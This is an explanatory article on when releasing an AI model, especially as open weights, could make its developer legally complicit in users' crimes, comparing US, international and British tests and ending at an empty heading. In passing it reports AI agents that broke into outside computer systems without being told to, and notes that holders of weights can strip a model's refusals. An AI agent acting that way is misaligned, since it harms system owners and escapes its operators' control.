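# When Releasing an AI Model Counts as Knowingly Assisting Its Misuse

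## How models are released and how the law treats suppliers

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can keep a model for their own staff, sell access to it or publish it for anyone to download. Once a model has many users, some of them will use it for crimes such as fraud, attacks on computer systems or making sexual images of real people. Those users are responsible for what they do, but the developer might share the responsibility if it supplied the model while nearly certain that somebody would misuse it. This is a question of complicity, also called aiding and abetting, which means responsibility for helping another person commit a wrong. Governments deal with a related question in advance through export control, when they decide whether a company may ship weapons or other sensitive goods abroad. Neither complicity law nor export control developed around products that strangers can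 copy without limit, and how well they apply to a model depends first on how the developer supplies it.

### From internal use to open weights

A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Everyone else must send requests to someone who is running it, often through an API (application programming interface), which connects a customer's software to a model on the provider's or a partner's computers.

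The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven release options, from models that outsiders cannot use to models whose weights, code and training data are free to download without restriction. The table condenses that range and adds an intermediate option, download by vetted recipients, which the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA) gives as an example of layered access.

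| Form of release | What the developer can see | What it can stop | What it can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Whatever its staff do with the model | Any use | It can withdraw the model entirely |
| Hosted application, such as a chatbot | Requests and answers | Single requests, accounts, the whole service | It can repair or withdraw the model for everyone, but not take back answers already given |
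| API access | Requests and answers, but little of the product that the customer builds around them | The same | The same |
| API access with customisation | Also the examples that the customer submits to adapt the model | Also the customisation | It can also delete the adapted version |
| Download by vetted recipients | Who has the weights, and as much about their use as they report | Further deliveries | It can demand deletion but can hardly verify it |
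| Open weights | At most, some download figures | Downloads from hosting sites that cooperate | Nothing, for copies already taken |

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to capability, lists what a developer can do when it hosts its own model: monitor usage, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, also count monitoring API customers as a means of intervention, but note that it raises concerns about surveillance and privacy. Monitoring is also partial, since a provider may see a request for a polite letter about an overdue bill and be unable to tell that the bill is fictitious. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation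 Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, concede that API providers see little of what happens downstream. Users can also get around a hosted model's safeguards with their prompts, though the provider then has a chance to notice and respond.

Vetted download is an intermediate case. The developer knows who has the weights and can bind them by contract, but one leak turns the arrangement into an open release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore places the critical boundary at the point where weights become public. Publishing the code and training data as well, as "open source" strictly implies, helps researchers considerably but takes little further control from the developer, which lost it when the weights became public.

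### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer that regrets an open release can ask hosting sites to remove the files. Bengio and colleagues regard removal as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere or may have stored one already. NTIA recounts that the French company Mistral AI published one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it. Takedown requests may work better for very large models, because their users tend to rent commercial data centres. Still, a developer cannot close a model after opening it, though it can open a closed one later. A provider that hosts a model can also correct a flaw for all its users at once, whereas one that publishes the model can only offer a corrected version, which users may not adopt.

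Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can alter the model until it no longer refuses, for far less than it costs to train a new one. Misusers don't need the skill to do this themselves because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one person can strip a model of its safeguards and pass the result to many others. Well-meaning users sometimes weaken safeguards by accident when they adapt a model. Licence terms that forbid harmful uses still apply, at least on paper. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt that developers can enforce them, and cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models served Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition.

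Someone who has a model's files still needs hardware to run it. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model on one's own hardware took at least $200,000 worth of processors. Renting processors costs less up front, and small models derived from DeepSeek's R1 could already run on a personal computer. Cost therefore delays some misusers of the largest models but does little to hinder other misusers.

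### What open release is good for

A user who holds the weights can also keep the same version for as long as they like, and no provider can change it or switch it off. Hospitals and banks can run the model without sending confidential records to anyone. Researchers can study its internal workings, which an API does not expose, and check the developer's claims about it. Security teams can adapt it to look for weaknesses in their own systems, and speakers of less common languages can improve how it handles those languages when a large company has no commercial reason to do so. NTIA adds that open weights help less wealthy institutions take part in AI research and reduce a few large developers' control of the market.

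The value of these benefits is harder to establish. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models and reasoned instead from related fields, citing an econometric estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national output in the long run. Bengio and colleagues judge that the benefits may outweigh the added risk "in the case of models that are not capable enough to be dangerous", depending on the risk tolerance of whoever decides. Tse and colleagues cite this judgement to support openness but omit the condition about capability, which matters most for the strongest models.

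### Complicity

A man asks a hardware dealer for bolt cutters and mentions that he plans to steal bicycles from outside the station that night. The dealer sells him a pair, and the man steals two bicycles.

To treat the dealer as an accomplice, a court needs three things. The first is a wrong committed by someone else, called the principal, which here is the customer's theft. The second is a contribution to that wrong. The sale would have contributed nothing if the man had left the cutters at home and wheeled away an unlocked bicycle. The third is the mental element, the state of mind that the law requires of the helper. If the customer had kept quiet about his plans, the sale would have been ordinary trade. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on criminal liability and generative AI, explains that US law typically requires an aider and abettor to act with the purpose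 of seeing the crime succeed. Other legal tests require only knowledge, and the choice of test can decide a case.

An AI developer is more like a dealer who has sold bolt cutters for thirty years, and is quite sure that some went to thieves, than like the dealer who hears a confession over the counter. The long-time dealer knows that his sales will lead to thefts, but he could not identify any particular thief or theft. The central difficulty in applying complicity to AI models is whether that kind of knowledge can ever make him an accomplice.

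The form of release also affects what a supplier knows when it assists a misuser. An API provider supplies the model anew with each request, so it may learn of a customer's misuse and then have to decide whether to keep serving that customer. But a developer that publishes weights does everything it will ever do for misusers on the day of release, when it knows least about who they will be, unless it later issues updates or gives support.

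### The export licence

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item abroad. Governments require one for weapons and for many dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The exporter applies before shipment, and officials assess the item, the recipient and the intended use.

Suppose a manufacturer of night-vision sights receives an order from a foreign interior ministry. Licensing officials will want to know what the sights can do, whether the ministry is the real buyer, which units will use them, how those units have behaved and whether the ministry might pass the sights on to someone else. They can then grant the licence, attach conditions or refuse. Regimes differ on how much danger calls for refusal, and lawyers disagree about what the Arms Trade Treaty's threshold, "overriding risk", means.

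Licensing complements complicity law because it applies before a release. A court deciding on complicity starts from a wrong already committed and works back to what the supplier did and knew, which gives a supplier rather little guidance beforehand. Licensing gives the supplier things to check, and these correspond fairly well to what a court would later examine. Studying the item shows what it could contribute to a wrong, and studying recipients and uses shows who the principals might be and what they might do. The written record of both is evidence of what the supplier knew, and it may count against the supplier as easily as for it.

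The comparison with export licensing has limits. A licence application normally names a recipient, but an open release has none, so the developer can only consider what kinds of people are likely to download the model. An exporter also has to satisfy an official, whereas a developer using the same method often assesses its own release. Using the method also doesn't imply that anyone needs a licence to publish weights.

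### Liability, culpability and policy

Legal liability for a release depends on the law in force, moral culpability on what the developer knew and could have done, and the wisdom of the release on all its likely effects compared with the alternatives. A developer that expects serious harm, could easily prevent it and does not care may deserve blame even if the release is lawful. A release may also turn out to be a mistake for which nobody deserves much blame, for example when a careful developer tested the model honestly but missed a dangerous ability.

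Arguments about open models often shift from one of these to another. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, objects to the idea that public benefit should excuse open-source developers from liability, and traces it to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that shielded charities from liability for harm they caused. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, would likewise hold open and proprietary systems to the same standards, with a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research. If Choi and Atkinson are right, the benefits of openness are a reason for governments to permit or encourage it, but they do not show that a particular developer took due care. The benefits can still have some bearing on due care, which depends partly on what would be lost by taking precautions. Carelessness alone does not make a developer an accomplice. Negligence does not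 require awareness that anybody will commit a wrong, so it is an easier claim for victims to bring than knowing assistance.

### Whether any court has held a publisher liable

As of early December 2026, no known judgment holds a developer liable as an accomplice for publishing weights, though some claims have come close.

Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, is the defendant in two of them. In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, artists alleged that the company induced copyright infringement by distributing its models for free. Inducement is a civil claim similar to criminal complicity. The judge let the claim proceed, relying on the artists' allegations that the models were built largely on copyrighted works and necessarily drew on them when in use, and on a statement by the company's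 chief executive that the model could "recreate" its training images. He distinguished the case from the sale of video recorders, where courts will not presume a bad intent merely because the seller knows that some buyers infringe. At that stage a judge must take the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so the order does not establish liability. The order also depends on what the artists say the model contains, so its reasoning would not easily apply to a model that merely helps a fraudster write letters.

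The second case concerns sexual images of children. On 7 July 2026 the law firm Lieff Cabraser added Stability AI to a class action against Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), the plaintiffs say that an app on one perpetrator's phone relied on Stability AI's image generation tools. They also allege that the company restricted one version of its model, found that users disliked it and loosened the restrictions in later releases. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* quotes the complaint's central claim that such misuse was foreseeable unless the company built safeguards into the model itself. Stability AI replied that it takes its ethical responsibilities seriously and has "implemented robust safeguards". The claims that Michigan Public lists include negligence,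 defective design, public nuisance and benefiting from sex trafficking, but not aiding and abetting.

Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* describes a ruling that let an aiding-and-abetting claim go forward against Google for providing computing infrastructure to the chatbot company Character.AI. But Google was serving one identified business customer, which is very different from publishing files for strangers.

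Criminal liability looks more remote, at least in the United States. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime", and that contributing to an open-source project does not make a developer an accomplice without a specific intent to assist. He was speaking about digital assets, though he called the law "technology neutral", and a statement of prosecution policy does not bind a later administration. Just Security discusses the liability of helpers, which it calls secondary liability, mainly for companies that operate a model or build it into their own services, and a company that only publishes weights does neither. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), which deals with abuse images, similarly concludes that the original developer's liability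 is harder to establish when somebody else has modified the model, because the developer is further removed from the perpetrator.

Legislators may change the law. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in autumn 2026 several US senators from both parties called for makers of advanced models, as well as users, to face civil and criminal liability when somebody misuses the models.

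## Choosing the legal test: purpose, knowledge or risk

A supplier can assist a crime while hoping that it succeeds, knowing that it will happen or only suspecting that it might. Legal systems differ on what state of mind complicity requires, and a developer whose model has users in many countries may face several tests at once. The strictest tests are hard for a prosecutor or plaintiff to satisfy because they require the helper to have wanted the crime. The loosest require only that the helper should have realised what could happen.

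### Wanting the crime to succeed

US federal law punishes anyone who aids or abets a federal crime as if they had committed it. Judge Learned Hand set out the classic test for aiding and abetting in *United States v. Peoni* (1938). Peoni had sold counterfeit notes to a buyer who resold them to a third man, and prosecutors charged Peoni with helping the third man to possess them. Hand held that a helper must want the crime to happen and try, by his own acts, to make it succeed. The court reversed Peoni's conviction because, although he may well have expected the buyer to resell the notes, it made no difference to him whether that happened. The Supreme Court later adopted Hand's test.

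Purpose in this sense differs from motive. A supplier who cares only about money can still want a crime to succeed if his income depends on it. The boundary between purpose and knowledge is also less settled than Hand's formula suggests. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that someone who takes an active part in a crime with full advance knowledge of what it involves intends that crime. The justices expressly left open whether the same is true of a gun dealer who sells to a criminal, knowing but not caring what the buyer will do.

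The Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, uses similar language. Article 25(3)(c) covers a person who assists a crime, or provides the means for it, "for the purpose of facilitating" its commission. In a 2016 witness-tampering case against the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba and four associates, the trial judges took this to mean that the helper must aim to facilitate the offence, and that knowing the help would do so was not enough. Article 25(3)(d) sets a looser test for crimes by a group acting with a common purpose, under which a contributor need only know that the group intends to commit the crime. The court tries only individuals, and mainly for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. It could therefore try a developer's executives but not the company, and it has no jurisdiction over ordinary fraud.

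A purpose test would cover a developer only if somebody responsible for the release wanted misusers to succeed. Companies rarely admit to that, although the publisher of a murder manual did so for the sake of argument in *Rice v. Paladin* (1997). Courts usually have to infer purpose from how a supplier does business.

### Sugar and morphine

In the late 1930s several traders in New York State sold sugar, yeast and cans that ended up at illegal stills, and prosecutors charged them with conspiring with the distillers. Hand's court threw out the convictions in *United States v. Falcone*, because a seller does not make his buyers' venture his own merely by carrying on a normally lawful trade, knowing that some buyers will misuse the goods. The Supreme Court affirmed in 1940 on a narrower ground. Even if the traders knew where the sugar was going, the government had not shown that they knew of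 any conspiracy among the distillers, and nobody can join a conspiracy without knowing it exists.

By contrast, the Supreme Court upheld a drug wholesaler's conviction for conspiracy in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943). The company was licensed and sold morphine by mail, with discounts for large quantities. The Federal Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that doctors with drug convictions were buying from it, and that an average doctor needed about 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. It kept supplying a small-town doctor in South Carolina, who by the end was receiving 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month and passing them on to addicts and dealers. The Court reasoned that knowledge can support an inference of intent when the seller also encourages the illegal trade and has a stake in it.

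They also distinguished between the goods. Anyone may buy sugar, but the law restricts morphine because of what people do with it, so a seller can infer much more from a huge order for morphine than from a huge order for sugar. A general-purpose language model is closer to sugar. A model that stood out mainly for its ability to guide untrained people through producing a pathogen would be closer to morphine, even if no law restricted it. But *Direct Sales* relied on repeated orders from one customer, and someone who publishes weights receives no orders.

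### Backpage, FedEx and Twitter

Just Security compares two more recent prosecutions. Backpage was a website for classified advertisements, many of them for prostitution. The Justice Department seized it in 2018 and charged seven people under the Travel Act, which requires a specific intent to promote or facilitate unlawful activity. According to the indictment, employees published advertisements after removing explicit offers of sex for money, coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators and capped the number of reports sent to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children. The company also pursued the market that its competitor Craigslist had abandoned. Two officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others, though it convicted one of them, co-founder Michael Lacey, only of money laundering.

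Prosecutors charged FedEx in 2014 with delivering drugs for online pharmacies that sold them without valid prescriptions. They alleged that the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Food and Drug Administration and members of Congress had warned the company, and that it kept shipping after some of the pharmacies' operators were convicted. The government dropped the case four days into the trial without explanation. The judge had reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove intent. He had also asked to hear from two federal drug agents who dealt with FedEx regularly and had never told it to stop.

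Just Security draws three distinctions between Backpage and FedEx. Backpage gave detailed help with the illegal part of its customers' business, much of that help was useful only to people breaking the law, and it built its strategy around them. FedEx gave pharmacies the same service as everybody else. These distinctions are sensible, but they come from one set of convictions and one abandoned prosecution. FedEx's competitor UPS paid $40 million to settle similar allegations, so a company in FedEx's position cannot count on the same outcome. A prosecutor applying these distinctions to AI would focus on developers that adjust a model to produce illegal material more easily, teach users to evade safeguards or court criminal customers.

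*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) shows that US courts can require more than knowledge even when a statute refers to knowledge. After the Islamic State group killed a man in an Istanbul nightclub, his relatives sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under an antiterrorism law that covers anyone who "knowingly" provides substantial assistance. They said the companies knew the group was recruiting and raising money on their platforms and did too little to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", but the platforms had treated the group's members like other users and had only a remote connection to the attack.

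### Cox v. Sony: inducement and tailoring

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) concerned a supplier that had received far more specific warnings. Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a monitoring company working for Sony and other music companies sent it 163,148 notices, each linking illegal file sharing to a particular connection. Cox sent subscribers warnings, then suspended their service, and could terminate it after 13 notices. Sony pointed out that Cox had terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

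The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that, until then, lower courts had held a party liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. The appeals court applied that rule and upheld the finding against Cox. The justices unanimously reversed. Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for users' infringement only if it intended them to infringe, and that a plaintiff can show this intent in only two ways.

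One is inducement, which means actively encouraging infringement through specific acts. The file-sharing companies in *Grokster* (2005) did this by promoting their software as a way to copy music illegally. The other is tailoring, which means providing a service that has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. In 1984, when Sony was the defendant, the court applied that rule and refused to hold it liable for selling Betamax video recorders, since people could use them to record a programme and watch it later. The music companies could show neither inducement nor tailoring, because Cox had discouraged infringement, though weakly, and most internet use is lawful.

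Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the outcome but thought the majority was wrong to exclude ordinary aiding and abetting. She noted that the majority's rule would protect a provider that sold a connection to a customer who said his last provider had cut him off for piracy. She also relied on the common-law principle that a person who acts while substantially certain of a consequence can count as intending it. Someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody could therefore be liable for aiding the shooting without wishing anyone harm.

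Sotomayor limited this principle to sufficiently specific knowledge, so a developer's near certainty that its model will be misused may not be enough. She cited *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), in which the Supreme Court accepted that gun manufacturers knew some dealers sold illegally to Mexican drug cartels. The Court rejected Mexico's claim because it did not identify particular sales or show that the manufacturers knew which dealers were responsible. A claim that general would have required evidence of "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance". Cox knew which connections infringers had used, but not who the infringers were within a household, a university or a smaller internet company, and Sotomayor concluded that the claim failed for that reason.

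A developer that publishes weights knows even less than Cox did, and would probably escape liability under either opinion. The two opinions could lead to different results for an API provider, which may read the offending requests and know the business behind the account. It would then have much of the knowledge that Cox lacked in Sotomayor's analysis. Under the majority's rule, the provider would still escape liability if it had neither encouraged infringement nor tailored its service to it. The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make suits against AI companies over users' infringement harder to win. The artists suing Stability AI, whose inducement claim survived in 2024, now have to meet the narrower test.

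*Cox* interprets copyright law, so it does not govern a fraud prosecution or a claim by someone whose image was faked using a model. Courts may still borrow its reasoning, because the majority treated it as an old, general principle that selling with "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" of unlawful use is not enough for liability.

### What Cisco v. Doe decided

Members of the Chinese spiritual movement Falun Gong accused the technology company Cisco of much closer involvement than anything in *Cox*. They alleged that Cisco designed a surveillance system for the Chinese authorities to identify Falun Gong members, advertised it as useful for the campaign against them, and kept improving it from California. They also alleged that officials used the system to find people whom they then tortured. If proven, these allegations would be strong evidence of tailoring.

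The U.S. Supreme Court did not reach that point in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), because it decided only which suits two statutes allow. The justices held, by six votes to three, that courts may not create new rights to sue under the Alien Tort Statute, an eighteenth-century law about breaches of international law. They also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act, which allows suits against a person who "subjects" somebody to torture, does not cover people who aid and abet it. Only Sotomayor dissented on that second issue. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action Under Alien Tort Statute* (2026) concludes that the ruling largely ends corporate liability under the older statute, since nearly all such claims alleged aiding and abetting.

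The decision removes one way for foreign victims to sue a developer in the United States. The justices did not address the mental element of complicity. They reversed the appeals court's judgment without discussing its finding that knowledge is sufficient under international law. The decision also does not affect criminal prosecutions, aiding-and-abetting claims under statutes that expressly provide for them, ordinary negligence suits under state law, or cases in foreign courts.

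### The neutral-tool argument

In its August 2025 statement about writing code, the Justice Department also said more broadly that developers of "neutral tools, with no criminal intent" should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse (quoted in Just Security). There are strong reasons for this position. A tool with many lawful uses benefits people who have done nothing wrong, the supplier often cannot tell which buyers are dangerous, and it is the user who decides to commit a crime. If suppliers were liable whenever they knew in general terms that misuse occurred, they might withdraw useful products or start investigating their customers.

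Yet the argument depends heavily on assuming that the developer acted "with no criminal intent", which is what a prosecutor would have to disprove. A model is also less clearly neutral than a telephone line. The developer chooses the training data, decides which requests the model should refuse and may adapt it to particular tasks. Training a model on many working exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) shapes what it is good for in a way that running a cable into a house does not.

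US courts have been reluctant to treat missing safeguards as proof of intent. In *Cox* the majority repeated the warning from *Grokster* that failure to prevent infringement cannot create liability on its own. Sotomayor noted that the Court in *Grokster* had still counted the absence of filters as evidence, alongside the advertising and a revenue model that depended on heavy use. Weak safeguards can therefore strengthen a case against a developer that has also promoted misuse, but a developer that merely left them weak has a good defence under a purpose standard.

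### Knowing help and the war crimes tribunals

The United Nations tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda used a knowledge standard. In *Furundžija* (1998), the Yugoslavia tribunal held that a helper must know that his acts assist the crime but need not share the perpetrator's intent. He need not know exactly which crime will follow, provided he is aware that one of several will probably occur and one of them does. In *Ntakirutimana* (2004), the Rwanda tribunal applied the same principle to genocide, holding that someone who knows that the killers mean to destroy a group can be guilty of aiding them without wanting the group destroyed.

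Judges then disagreed about whether the help must also be "specifically directed" at the crime. Momčilo Perišić, chief of staff of the Yugoslav Army, oversaw the supply of weapons, fuel and personnel to Bosnian Serb forces that committed atrocities. In 2013 the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges acquitted him because the aid supported a war effort that included lawful fighting, and the prosecution had not shown that he directed the aid towards the crimes. Later that year the Special Court for Sierra Leone refused to adopt this requirement when it upheld the conviction of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia. The Yugoslavia tribunal rejected the requirement in *Šainović* (2014), and did so again in 2015 when it overturned the acquittals of two Serbian security officials. The requirement now has little support.

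The dispute matters to suppliers of general-purpose goods because a specific direction requirement would protect almost all of them. Publishing weights for everyone is about as undirected as help can be. Without that requirement, a developer would have to argue that it didn't know enough to be liable, and the tribunals' cases offer no close precedent for that argument. Their defendants knew which army, militia or official they were assisting. So did the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat, whom courts in the Netherlands convicted for selling Iraq a chemical used to make mustard gas. *Furundžija* relaxes what a helper must know about the crime, but it doesn't follow that the helper can know as little about who commits it.

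Governments are subject to a parallel rule. Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001) makes a state responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act if it does so "with knowledge of the circumstances" and the act would also be wrongful if the assisting state committed it. The text mentions only knowledge, but the commission's commentary sets a much stricter requirement, that the assisting state intended to facilitate the wrongful conduct.

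A state that wants to keep exporting arms will prefer the commentary, which requires intent, while its critics can point out that the text governments endorsed does not. One way to reconcile the two is to infer intent when a state provides aid knowing that it will almost certainly be used to commit a wrong, much as Sotomayor reasoned in *Cox*. The rule would apply to a government that gave a model to another government's security service. It does not apply to private companies, but it shows that even specialists drafting a rule carefully could not choose between knowledge and purpose.

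### Belief and likelihood in British law

Under English law, a supplier can be guilty of encouraging or assisting a crime even if nobody goes on to commit it. Sections 44 to 46 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 make it an offence to do something capable of encouraging or assisting a crime with any of three states of mind. Section 44 requires an intention to encourage or assist, and foreseeing that consequence is not enough by itself. Section 45 covers someone who believes that the crime will be committed and that their act will help. Section 46 covers someone who believes that one or more of several crimes will be committed but has no belief about which.

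Of all the tests in use, section 46 most closely describes an open release. A developer might predict in an internal report that people will use its new model for fraud, blackmail and attacks on computers, and then publish the weights. It would then believe that at least one of those crimes will occur and that the model will help, and the section does not expressly require it to know who will commit them. Working outside Britain may not protect the developer, because section 52 allows prosecution wherever the helper was, if he believed that the crime he anticipated might take place at least partly in England or Wales.

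Applied literally, section 46 would also catch a mobile phone company. The company's protection would come from section 50, which gives a defence to people who acted reasonably, and from prosecutors' discretion. Sections 47 to 49 add conditions, including what the helper must believe or foresee about the other person's guilty state of mind. There is no known prosecution of a model developer under these sections, and a court might well hesitate to treat a statistical forecast as a belief that an offence "will be committed".

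The Computer Misuse Act 1990 goes further for hacking. Section 3A makes it an offence to supply an article "believing that it is likely to be used" to commit or assist a computer misuse offence. "Article" includes programs and data in electronic form, which seems to cover model weights. Likelihood is easier to establish than certainty, but it depends on whether one considers a single copy or the whole release. Any given copy of a popular model is very unlikely to be used for hacking, but if a million copies are supplied, someone will almost certainly use one to hack.

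In its guidance, the Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most prosecutions in England and Wales, tells prosecutors to consider whether a tool was made for crime, whether it is widely available through legitimate channels and whether many people use it lawfully. Prosecutors should also consider what thought the supplier gave to potential users, for example whether the supplier gave the tool to a vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly. Most of these factors would favour the developer of an ordinary open model, but the last would not. The guidance does not change the statute, so the developer of a model with exceptional hacking ability faces more legal risk under section 3A than under any US purpose test.

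### The Senate proposal for developer liability

Some American legislators want an even looser test. In the autumn of 2026, after AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had broken into outside computer systems, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act. 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to take reasonable precautions against it.

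The existing statute is poorly suited to hacks by AI agents. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at the companies told the agents to break in. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring a charge under the current law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer specialising in AI governance, thinks that after several incidents a company can no longer deny that it knew what its agents might do. But a company can know that an agent is capable of hacking without knowing that it will attack a particular system.

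Under the Hawley-Murphy proposal, that distance would hardly matter. Any developer of an advanced model now knows, or ought to know, that the model can hack, so the only real dispute would be over whether the precautions were reasonable. This is essentially negligence with criminal penalties. It would be especially awkward for open-weight developers, because users can remove their precautions. The reported terms do not distinguish between an agent that goes astray and one that a criminal directs, so it is unclear how far the bill would apply to deliberate misuse.

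Its prospects are equally uncertain. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that the two senators had introduced it. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported the same day that Hawley was at odds with much of his party and the White House. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that Republican senators had just blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills.

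*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were also discussing a separate "duty of care" that would require companies to design products to prevent catastrophic risks. Congress had not enacted the Hawley-Murphy bill by early December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless its sponsors reintroduce it. They may then find more support, since Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing legislation on company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

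### Is knowledge enough for blame?

Someone judging a release morally need not adopt any court's test. A purpose test looks too narrow because it excuses a supplier who is indifferent to the crime. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), the English judge Patrick Devlin imagined a man who sells a gun for use in a murder but cares only about the money, not whether the victim lives. Devlin considered him an abettor, and most people would surely blame him. Companies usually want revenue rather than crime, so a purpose test would excuse nearly all of them. Another reason to prefer a knowledge test is that a company that learns of a danger can stop or take precautions.

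A knowledge test is met almost automatically when a product has enough users. Suppose that each person who downloads a model has a one-in-a-million chance of committing a serious crime with it, independently of the others. With *n* downloads, the chance of at least one such crime is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*n*, which is about 10% for 100,000 downloads and more than 99.99% for ten million. The developer of the more popular model can be practically certain of a crime, even though its model is no more dangerous in any one person's hands. If that certainty were enough to make the developer liable, every large manufacturer of kitchen knives would be liable too, a problem Hand seems to have recognised in *Falcone*.

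A knowledge standard may also reward ignorance. A developer that tests its model thoroughly will learn of more possible misuses than one that doesn't, and so appear more culpable. Treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge reduces this problem, but a developer that was merely incurious would still benefit from not testing.

Legislators and law reformers have tried compromises. In the 1950s, a draft of the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code proposed treating a person as an accomplice if he knowingly gave substantial help, but the institute chose to require purpose instead. New York later created a lesser offence of criminal facilitation, which covers people who believe they are probably helping someone who intends to commit a crime, and who do in fact help. Grading the offence this way is also morally attractive, because it assigns an indifferent supplier some blame without equating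 him with the criminal.

The best approach is to require a developer to justify its conduct once it knows its model will be misused. A developer that foresees fraud by unidentified users can often give a good justification, especially if the model adds little to what fraudsters already have and further precautions would have greatly burdened honest users. It would need a far stronger justification if it foresaw mass casualties, even at a much lower probability. Once it knows that a particular customer is preparing a particular crime, it can rarely justify continuing to help.

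### The tests applied to three releases

The table covers three cases: an ordinary open release of a general-purpose model, a model that its developer advertises to criminals for committing crimes, and an API operator that has received a credible report about a named customer. In each case, someone is assumed to commit the kind of wrong that the test covers, with help from the model. The answers are estimates because no court has decided such cases.

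| Test | Ordinary open release | Release marketed for crime | API operator with a credible report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose: US aiding and abetting; Rome Statute, Article 25(3)(c) | Not liable without evidence that the developer wanted misuse | Probably liable; the marketing is evidence of purpose | Probably not liable for continuing ordinary service; special help would change that |
| Inducement or tailoring: *Cox*, for copyright only | Not liable if the model has substantial lawful uses | Liable if the marketing encourages infringement | Not liable unless it encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it |
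| Knowledge with specific direction: *Perišić*, now largely rejected | Not liable | Probably liable | Probably not liable if the customer gets the same service as others |
| Knowledge alone: *Furundžija*, *Šainović* | Doubtful, because the developer does not know who the criminals are | Probably liable | Probably liable if it becomes aware of the crime and continues |
| State assistance: Article 16, if the supplier and the wrongdoer are both states | Doubtful without knowledge of a particular wrong | Probably responsible if it markets the model to a state for that wrong | Responsible on the text if it knows; the commentary also requires intent |
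| Belief: Serious Crime Act, sections 45 and 46 | Possibly liable if it believes that crimes will follow; reasonableness is a defence | Probably liable, and under section 44 as well | Probably liable if it believes the report and continues unreasonably |
| Likelihood: Computer Misuse Act, section 3A, for hacking only | Arguable for a model with strong hacking abilities | Probably liable | Unclear, since the model stays with the operator; code that it produces could be the "article" |
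| Should have known: Hawley-Murphy proposal, for hacking by agents only | Would depend on whether removable safeguards count as reasonable | Probably liable | Would depend on how it responds to the report |

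## Establishing what the developer knew

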